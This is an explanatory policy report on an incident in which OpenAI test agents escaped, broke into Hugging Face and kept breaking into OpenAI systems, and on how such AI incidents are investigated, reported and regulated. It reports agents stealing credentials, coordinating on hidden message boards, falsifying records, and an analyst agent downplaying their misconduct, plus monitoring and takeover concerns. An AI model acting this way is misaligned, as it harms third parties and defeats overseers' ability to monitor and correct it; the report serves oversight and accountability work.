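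METR acknowledges that the AI agents often made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check the work but had to take much of it on trust. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

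A more troubling problem was GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to favor the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled the change as harmless. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that described this did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first agent may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

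GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Analysis by another developer's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential records.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. An investigator can check whether a particular message exists and which transcript it came from. An AI agent's summary of why hundreds of other agents acted as they did is much harder to check, and it is also where a sympathetic reader is most likely to make mistakes.

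### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The first six were which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

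METR had already published its own ideas about what such an investigation should cover, and the first six questions follow them closely. The agreement left out three others that METR had proposed:

- how the behaviour had arisen in training and how to correct it
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, which matters because agents from other companies have behaved in similar ways

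It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies.

Most of the persistent causes would lie in these excluded areas. For example, OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test on 27 June, eleven days before the intrusion began. Staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop. Although the outside investigators' agreement covered that date, it did not cover that decision. An accident board would want to know who made the decision, what they knew and whether anyone had the authority to overrule them. The NTSB asked the FAA similar questions about Route 4.

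The agreement also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI says that agents had been using unapproved message boards since May. The investigators had good reason to accept 13 July as the end of the attack on Hugging Face, since Hugging Face also reported cutting off access that day and the transcripts were consistent with this. But agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that public evidence cannot rule out that agents set up hidden copies of themselves inside the company in that period, though he doubts that they did. An outside investigator with records for six more days might have settled the question.

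The investigators also could not run the main model, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had locked down the model's weights by 23 July and stopped all use of it on 25 July, four days before the investigators arrived. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either.

OpenAI had an obvious safety reason to shut down a model that had just escaped from a test, but the shutdown meant that investigators could only read what the agents had done. They could not give the model the same task with clearer instructions, or with a reliable way to report that the task was impossible, and see whether it still broke the rules. Experiments like these are the best way to separate possible causes. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so it could still allow these experiments later under tight security.

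Some of the other evidence was less reliable. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By then, agents had gained enough control over its systems that they could feasibly have deleted or edited messages. The investigators thought tampering was unlikely to have seriously affected their copy, but could not rule it out. The transcripts also did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

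### How independent was it?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. This safeguard is useful because readers at least learn when something important is missing.

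Critics say that no other industry would call such a report independent. OpenAI set the questions and the dates, could cut text from the report and could decline to invite the same people next time. Critics also argue that three people were too few for an incident of this size, and some think the investigators should have refused to take part on these terms. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describe the investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. Senator Richard Blumenthal has asked OpenAI about the restrictions it placed on the investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

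METR concedes part of the criticism. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It still stands by its conclusions, and says OpenAI answered its questions openly and set a strong precedent. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the computing credits.

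The report deserves a fair amount of trust on the questions it covered. When the investigators said in their drafts that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI gave them far more of it, although it could have let them publish a weaker report. The arrangement also did not stop them from later describing the incident in terms OpenAI would be unlikely to choose. Platformer reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, soon wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

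The critics are right about the excluded questions. The investigators had agreed to study the agents' behaviour, so they could press for more transcripts, but they had no comparable way to press for interviews about the decision of 27 June. Companies involved in an NTSB investigation do not decide what the board investigates. As Platformer points out, OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail, so next time it or another developer could allow a narrower investigation or none.

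### OpenAI's planned changes and the models that followed

OpenAI addressed the excluded questions in its own report, published the same day. The outside investigators did not see that report beforehand, and their remit did not include checking it. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's post-mortem of 29 July contained more technical evidence.

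Most of the changes that OpenAI announced concern how it tests and supervises models, so they could apply to later models as well:

- It is cutting its research systems off from the internet, apart from a short list of approved destinations.
- It is extending automatic monitoring of agents' chains of thought, with the aim of covering all work in which a model can use tools.
- Staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
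- It will test the alignment of models that it uses only internally, as well as those it releases.
- It will define who has the authority to stop a test, isolate a system or notify other companies.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company was judging the system against an incident it already understood. A better test would be whether the monitoring catches agents doing something its designers had not expected. When OpenAI published the report, it was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the earlier warnings.

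The outside report came out while GPT-5.6 Sol was still OpenAI's newest flagship. GPT-6 Astra followed eight days later, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Solender and Curi, the incident led OpenAI to slow the release of its own model. Even so, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was shorter than the company's median gap.

Eight days is enough time to change some safeguards but probably not to retrain a model. But OpenAI had known about the incident since July and had been seeing the investigators' drafts since the start of August, so it could act on their findings before publication, while Hugging Face and other developers had to wait.

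The excluded period may be especially relevant to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that one of the models that broke into its systems on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra but had different later training. The outside investigators studied a research model that OpenAI had already shut down and a public model that it was about to replace, but they could not study the break-in involving a model closely related to the next one.

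### The Senate inquiry

Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his inquiry two weeks after the reports came out. In his letter of 9 September, he cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He called it reckless that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew about the agents' behaviour, and complained that it had "redacted many important details" from its report. Solender and Curi report that he asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions by 1 October and to provide documents on the incident and its internal policies.

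His inquiry could therefore cover much of what the outside investigators could not examine, including what staff knew and why they let the tests continue. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, which METR and Redwood Research cannot. But senators don't have a team that can analyse 1,300 transcripts, and a politician who has already called the company reckless is not a neutral investigator. That is one reason some lawmakers want a permanent federal body for such cases.

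Senator Blumenthal, a Democrat, gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer his letter. His Democratic colleague Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI answered the senators by pointing to its investigation and report.

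The subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, one day before OpenAI's answers were due. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Witnesses described the attack, but much of the discussion was about policy. Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause, and senators disagreed over whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

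The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. The group wants a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The hearing is the latest reported step in the Senate inquiry. By early December the inquiry had been open for almost three months, about three times as long as the outside investigation took from agreement to publication.

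## Reporting deadlines and keeping evidence from withdrawn models

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion one day after finding the evidence, although state law may not have required it to tell anyone. California and the EU already require developers to report some serious AI incidents within days, and New York will do so from January 2027. Under these rules, the authorities receive a short account long before the developer releases its next flagship model, but the rules do much less to ensure that anyone can still examine the model involved in the incident a year later.

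| Rule | Incidents covered | First report due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In use by developers that signed it |
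| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | High-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| White House demand | Incidents involving developers' models | Immediately | Officials are designing the process |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Under the enacted text, the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, which can be months after it happens, although a California State Assembly analysis counts from the incident itself. A separate warning, due within 24 hours, goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police.

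The report can be very short. The law lists four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The list does not include the model's version. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, far less than Waymo risked if it did not fully answer the road safety regulator's questions.

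The public learns even less, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes identifying details. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. An incident that a developer reports later that month would therefore first appear in the summary due in January 2028, about a year later, which is as long as the NTSB took to explain the Reagan National collision.

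New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026), so the Act does not widen the range of incidents that must be reported.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. A four-item report is a start, but it provides little such evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies the same weakness in all three state laws, which require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep.

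### Why the Hugging Face incident may not have counted

Three of the four categories in the shared definition require actual harm: death or injury from the theft or alteration of a model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The intrusion at Hugging Face caused none of these harms.

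The fourth category does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met the condition about testing, since OpenAI was measuring hacking ability and had not set out to provoke a real attack. They were less sure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet, as the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt. They concluded that it was unclear whether the laws applied.

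The falsified records that the outside investigators found in August strengthened the case for deception. A developer deciding in July whether it had to report would not have known about them unless it had already done the same work. Whether an incident meets the definition therefore depends on facts that an investigation may take weeks to establish, but a first report is meant to tell the authorities that there is something to investigate.

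### Staged reports in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns that phrase into dates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Its safety chapter sets out three stages:

| Report | Deadline |
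|---|---|
| First | 2 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| | 5 days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out |
| | 10 days, for a death |
| | 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
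| Interim | At least every four weeks after the first report, until the developer has resolved the incident |
| Final | 60 days after the incident is resolved |

The reports should cover the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. They should also analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed, and mention related near misses. If a developer does not yet know something, it can say so in the report and add the information later.

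If the code had governed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would have had to submit a first report by 25 July, five days after it linked its agents to the intrusion. If switching off the main model on 25 July counted as resolving the incident, the final report would have been due by 23 September, four weeks after the outside investigators published theirs. These dates are illustrative because OpenAI could have argued that the code did not cover a research model it never released.

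This is the closest thing in AI law to an accident board's preliminary report, and its deadlines are short. If a developer resolved an incident within two weeks, the final report would come after about the median interval between flagship models. But the developer writes the report at every stage and sends it to officials, and there is no general duty to publish it. The code also expects an account of the cause, which accident boards deliberately leave out of early reports. This could push a developer to commit itself to a wrong explanation, as Microsoft did with its crash dump, although being allowed to leave gaps should help.

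Article 73 of the AI Act sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls safety equipment. The provider usually has 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It may send an incomplete report first. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect before those dates.

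Neither set of EU rules requires an independent investigation. Under Article 73, the provider investigates its own system, and the national authority decides what measures to take. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can demand documents, appoint independent experts and request access to the model. It could use those powers after an accident but is not required to, and it could not examine a model that the developer had already deleted.

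### The White House demand and the federal practices

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new task force on advanced AI then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. The task force had not yet set up a way for developers to do this, and a few days later it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design one.

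The following day, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The Hugging Face intrusion clearly fits the first definition, so the voluntary federal practices cover a case that the binding state laws may have missed.

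The federal document could gain some legal force through California. SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer may then choose to follow that document, and if it does, failing to comply violates state law.

These deadlines all have the same weakness, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. Even if Anthropic had reported within 72 hours of detection, about two months would have passed since the tip. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes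 that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from tests that summer. If they are right, companies will find some of these cases late or never, and what they can learn from the late ones will depend on which records they kept.

### What an investigator needs a year later

An investigator first needs the exact model version, meaning the weights themselves and not just a product name such as OpenAI's "chat-latest". The investigator also needs the settings, because the same weights can behave quite differently under another system prompt, with different tools or with the safety filters turned off. Arnold and Llerena list questions of this kind about the Hugging Face incident: what instructions and incentives the agents had, how their test environment restricted them, and how their safeguards differed from those on public models.

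Logs record what happened on the day of the accident. An agent's logs should include its inputs, the reasoning it wrote, and each action it took, with the time. Change records show how the system came to be as it was that day and what the developer changed afterwards. The road safety regulator asked Waymo for records like these.

| If this is missing | The investigator cannot establish |
|---|---|
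| The weights | How often the model would do the same thing again, or what would stop it |
| The settings | Whether the fault lay in the model or in how someone had set it up |
| The logs | What the model did, and in what order |
| The change records | When the fault appeared, and whether later versions have it |

Losing the weights matters so much because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can give a dangerous answer once and a harmless one the next time. If a fault appears in one run out of every 1,000, an investigator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is easy with a working copy of the model. If only the successor is available, 3,000 runs without the fault would suggest that the successor is safer, but would not show how likely the accident had been.

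Investigators can still put together a good account of events from logs without the model, and the outside investigators at OpenAI used little besides logs. Having the model without logs is worse, because an investigator can find out what the model is capable of but may be unable to tell whether it did that during the incident. Microsoft had a similar problem after its signing key was stolen, because logs were missing.

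### How long the law requires anyone to keep these things

When a developer redacts part of a safety document that it has to publish, SB 53 requires it to keep the full text for five years. The law does not require developers to keep logs or model weights after an incident.

The EU rules go further on record-keeping. Under the code of practice, developers keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, and technical documentation on each model until ten years after its release. Once the high-risk rules start, companies that provide or use high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. None of these rules expressly requires a developer to keep a model's weights.

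Suppose these periods had applied to an accident on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | The minimum period for keeping logs ends |
| August 2026 | A 12-month investigation reports |
| 11 December 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-5 |
| February 2027 | An 18-month investigation reports |
| August 2030 | The minimum period for keeping information gathered on the incident ends |
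| August 2035 | The period for keeping GPT-5's documentation ends |

The minimum retention period for the logs ends before even a quick investigation is over, and ten months before the model is withdrawn. If OpenAI had noticed the accident promptly, the relevant logs would have become part of the incident file, which is kept for five years, but after seven months it could already have deleted them lawfully. A short-lived model can be withdrawn before the retention period for its logs ends. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview 111 days after releasing it, so logs from its last day of service, if kept for six months, would have outlasted it by half a year.

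Keeping everything for longer reduces users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and EU data protection law bars companies from holding personal data longer than they need it. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected, citing its users' privacy, and the obligation ended that September.

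Once a company knows about an incident, however, keeping the relevant records takes little storage. If each of the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts contained a million tokens, the whole set would take up about five gigabytes as plain text, which fits on a phone. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fit on a single four-terabyte hard drive.

Running an old model costs far more than storing it, because it occupies specialised chips and someone has to maintain the software around it. Anthropic says it retires models partly because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in line with their number. But an investigation needs the model for only a few weeks and a handful of users.

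### What developers have promised

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models in significant internal use from then on, which matters because OpenAI used the main model in the Hugging Face incident only internally. If Anthropic keeps this commitment, the weights of its leading models should still exist when an investigation ends.

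Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and did not promise investigators access. The commitment concerns weights, so it does not guarantee that the company will still have the system prompt, tools or logs from a particular day. A court or a board with subpoena power could order Anthropic to produce the weights, but might still find it hard to recreate the conditions of the accident.

The retirement schedules that OpenAI and Google publish give the dates when customers will lose access to a model, but do not cover what happens to the weights afterwards. OpenAI sensibly put the weights of its deactivated research model into restricted storage, but this was a one-off decision rather than a general policy.

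Models with published weights are an exception. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep it, so the developer cannot recall every copy, and an investigator can test the original version years after the developer stops supporting it. The copies do not include the logs, which stay with whoever was running the model.

### Repairing a system without destroying the evidence

A developer that discovers a dangerous fault should fix it quickly, but the fix changes the system investigators want to examine. Article 73 partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider, after a serious incident, to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

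The rule is narrow. The provider must inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission, so it could send a message and start work the same afternoon. The rule refers to investigations that alter the system, so it is unclear whether it covers an emergency repair meant only to stop the harm. It also applies only to the provider of the high-risk system, who may be renting the underlying model from another company. A company that had built a recruitment tool on Gemini 3.7 Flash could have left its own software untouched and still lost the evidence when Google redirected its requests to a newer model. SB 53 has no comparable rule.

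For the model itself, developers can mostly avoid the conflict between preserving evidence and fixing the fault. An airline cannot repair a crashed aircraft and also keep it as it was, but a developer can store a copy of the model's weights and settings and change the live service minutes later. OpenAI could therefore withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update and still let researchers study it, as long as it kept a copy of the faulty version.

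Evidence that exists only while the system is running is harder to keep. An agent may have temporary files or half-finished work on a rented machine, and stopping the agent can erase them. Letting it continue is dangerous, and it may tamper with its own records. The message board from the Hugging Face incident would have been better evidence if OpenAI had copied it sooner.

Some good security practices make it harder to keep evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible and building ways to terminate their activity rapidly. Both reduce the harm an agent can do. But when a test machine deletes itself after each run, its contents are lost, except for any logs the developer sent elsewhere during the run. The same practices call for tamper-resistant logs, according to Hoefer, and a log that the agent cannot reach would survive the shutdown.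 The methods are still developing, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

Victims also hold evidence. A company that has just suffered a break-in wants to rebuild its servers and change its passwords, and can easily erase traces of the intruder in the process. AI reporting laws do not require it to wait. A prompt warning from the developer would at least give the victim a chance to copy its systems first. A warning could not have helped in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face had cut off the agents a week before OpenAI realised that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

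## Proposals for faster AI investigations and for delaying releases

Reporting rules give officials a developer's own account of an incident, but someone still has to check it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, researchers and members of Congress proposed several ways to do this. Most of the proposals focus on who should investigate and with what powers, and less on how soon the findings should appear. Some AI companies and lawmakers instead favour holding back the next model until people understand the current one better.

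### Who would investigate, and when

Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, wrote in the Guardian in September 2026 that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the events at OpenAI. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger and would examine only that incident. One agency would also take priority over the others, which could save time in cases like OpenAI's, where a Senate subcommittee and several individual senators had questions for the company and a number of state attorneys general were also interested.

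Before the incident, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already recommended an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, begins with gaps in existing law. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation. Kara proposes requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and the law would specify which data developers must keep. The brief also calls for more reliable ways to identify the agents responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents a week after it ended, so better attribution could let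 an investigation start days earlier.

METR published a proposal on 28 July 2026, the day before OpenAI agreed terms with the outside investigators. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the most serious cases of agents acting against people's intentions. They would ask what drove the behaviour, how training produced it and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. They would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first one could establish the basic facts sooner.

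The fastest deadline comes from an older proposal. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, divides the work into three phases:

- Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not threaten national security.
- If anything happens that weakens a claim in that argument, the developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency can coordinate an emergency effort to contain the harm.
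- The agency then investigates the cause, with access to the model, and can order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

This definition of an incident would save time. If a developer had claimed that its model could not help a programmer with no security training break into a realistic computer system, a single confirmed break-in of that kind would contradict the claim. The developer would have to report it without first working out how much damage it had done. But Ortega's plan covers only models in public use, so it would not cover the main model in the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI never intended to release. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal models too.

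Ortega would also have one agency both investigate and order changes, jobs that the United States divides between the NTSB and the FAA. The agency would not have to wait years for others to adopt its recommendations, as the NTSB has with ADS-B In. However, if safeguards it ordered failed, it would be investigating its own decisions.

States could act without waiting for Congress. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, designed for Utah. The framework gives officials a standard process to follow when an AI tool makes a mistake or causes harm. The process would work better for a faulty chatbot in a state benefits office than for a training failure at a California company, over which Utah's officials would have little leverage.

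| Proposal | When it would act | Who would investigate | Provision that affects speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | After a defined trigger | A federal body with outside experts | One agency takes priority |
| GovAI | After a serious incident or near miss | Independent investigators | Incentives for early reporting |
| METR | After the most serious incidents | Independent researchers | A short first investigation, then a full one |
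| Ortega | Within 24 hours of discovery | A government agency | 24-hour notice and emergency containment |
| Aspen framework | After a mistake or harm | State officials | A process agreed in advance |

These provisions mainly help an investigation start sooner. Of these, METR's two-stage approach most directly affects when the public gets information. It resembles how accident boards separate preliminary reports from final ones.

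### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress introduced many AI bills in 2026, and none of those described below had become law by early December. Two would create investigators: Senator Markey's bill, which Johnson reported on in September, and the bill for a joint cyber and AI review board, which DiMolfetta reported on in November. The others would mostly give the government more information about models or more power over them.

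| Bill | What it would do | When it would act |
|---|---|---|
| House bill of 25 June | Make developers report dangerous capabilities | Before an accident |
| Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down | During an emergency |
| Bipartisan House audit bill | Require independent security audits of the most powerful models | Before an accident |
| Markey's bill | Create a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and companies' oversight failures | After an accident |
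| Joint review board bill | Create a board for cyber and AI incidents | After an accident |
| FRONTIER Act | Create a regulator that can block dangerous models | Mostly before an accident |
| MONITOR Act | Create such a regulator and require its approval for advanced models | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Create such a regulator and place government evaluators inside AI companies | Before and during an accident |

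PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers the June bill. Representative Lieu's office says that six House members proposed the audit bill days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. The last three entries draw on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

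The Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would give the government its fastest way to intervene. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it would apply only in certain emergencies. A shutdown order could help or hinder an investigation. After OpenAI shut down its research model, outside investigators could not run it, so a good order would also require the company to store the model's weights and settings and let investigators use them under secure conditions.

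The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act could be useful on the first day of an investigation, because they would already have passes to the building and know the staff. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and a developer at the median pace would release seven flagship models in that time.

Congress could also move faster without a new law. In November 2026, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that the caucus plans to quickly bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after an incident. A briefing could inform lawmakers within days, but it would depend largely on what the developer chose to disclose.

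### A timetable for a rapid-response team

A rapid-response team is a group of investigators selected in advance who can start work within hours or days of an incident. The timetable below shows what such a team could do, based on provisions from the proposals and the pace of earlier investigations. It assumes that the law requires developers to keep evidence and give investigators access. Times are measured from when the developer notifies the team.

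| Time | Work | Evidence | What the team could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Order the developer and any victims to preserve evidence | The developer's notice and the victims' first accounts | That an investigation is open, which system it concerns and any immediate danger |
| First week | Copy the records and identify the exact model version | Logs, settings, change records, interviews with staff on duty | Warnings that help other companies check whether they are affected |
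| 30 days | Establish the order of events | Nearly all transcripts, plus records of similar incidents | A preliminary report and any urgent recommendations |
| 90 days | Run experiments on the model and its successor | Working copies of both | How often the fault occurs, what triggers it and whether the successor has it |
| One year | Examine training, testing and management | Training data, internal documents, interviews with managers | A final report with the cause and recommendations |

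Across the 17 intervals between flagship releases since June 2025, a team that received notice on the day each model came out would have issued its 30-day report before the next flagship in 15 cases, its 90-day report in five, and its one-year report in none. An incident later in a model's life would leave less time before the next release.

One investigator on call could send a preservation order, and the developer's engineers could copy the system within hours, so the team does not have to travel on the first day.

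In the first week, the team should find out whether a person directed the model. Hoefer explains that the federal practices of October 2026 distinguish an agent that crosses a boundary on its own from one that an outsider has tricked with hidden instructions. In the second case, the attacker may still be active. The team could also warn other potential victims. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later said that the Hugging Face agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls for timely notice to the people who can use it.

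The 30-day report is realistic because the outside investigators at OpenAI took 28 days from agreement to publication. An urgent recommendation could draw on records of earlier incidents, as the NTSB did after the Reagan National collision when it relied on years of recorded near misses. METR had comparable records before the Hugging Face intrusion. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments or hiding what they had done. With those records and the basic facts of the intrusion, a board could have urged every developer to cut its test systems off from the open internet without needing to know what had motivated the agents.

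The 90-day report should cover the model's motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a developer that adds a simple text filter to stop a model's bad behaviour. The filter may be enough if the model had an innocent reason for what it did, but a model that was deliberately undermining its developer would find a way around it, and the developer would need something stronger and more expensive. The article argues that a harmful action alone cannot show which kind of motive the model had, and that closer study has mostly turned up benign explanations. In the Hugging Face case, closer study made things look worse, because investigators discovered that agents had falsified records. An early verdict would have been unreliable both in that case and in the benign ones.

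By then the next flagship will usually be out, so the team should run every experiment on it as well. If the old model deletes files without permission in 3% of runs and its successor does so in 2%, the finding still applies to the new model. If the successor's rate is close to zero, the team can say the developer has probably fixed the fault and concentrate on how it got through testing.

The final report would cover questions like those Fortune (2026) asked about OpenAI, such as why the company did not stop the test and pause training after discovering the agents' message board. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) notes that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May. To find out what happened to that warning, investigators would need internal messages and interviews with managers. They might also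 need to run METR's most demanding experiment, which involves retraining a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

### Staffing, conflicts and access

A team of three working at the pace of the Hugging Face investigation would need almost three and a half years to investigate METR's 44 incidents. Developers may know of many more. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". A board could therefore collect reports of near misses widely, as GovAI recommends, but it could investigate only a few and would need criteria such as Arnold and Llerena's triggers to choose them.

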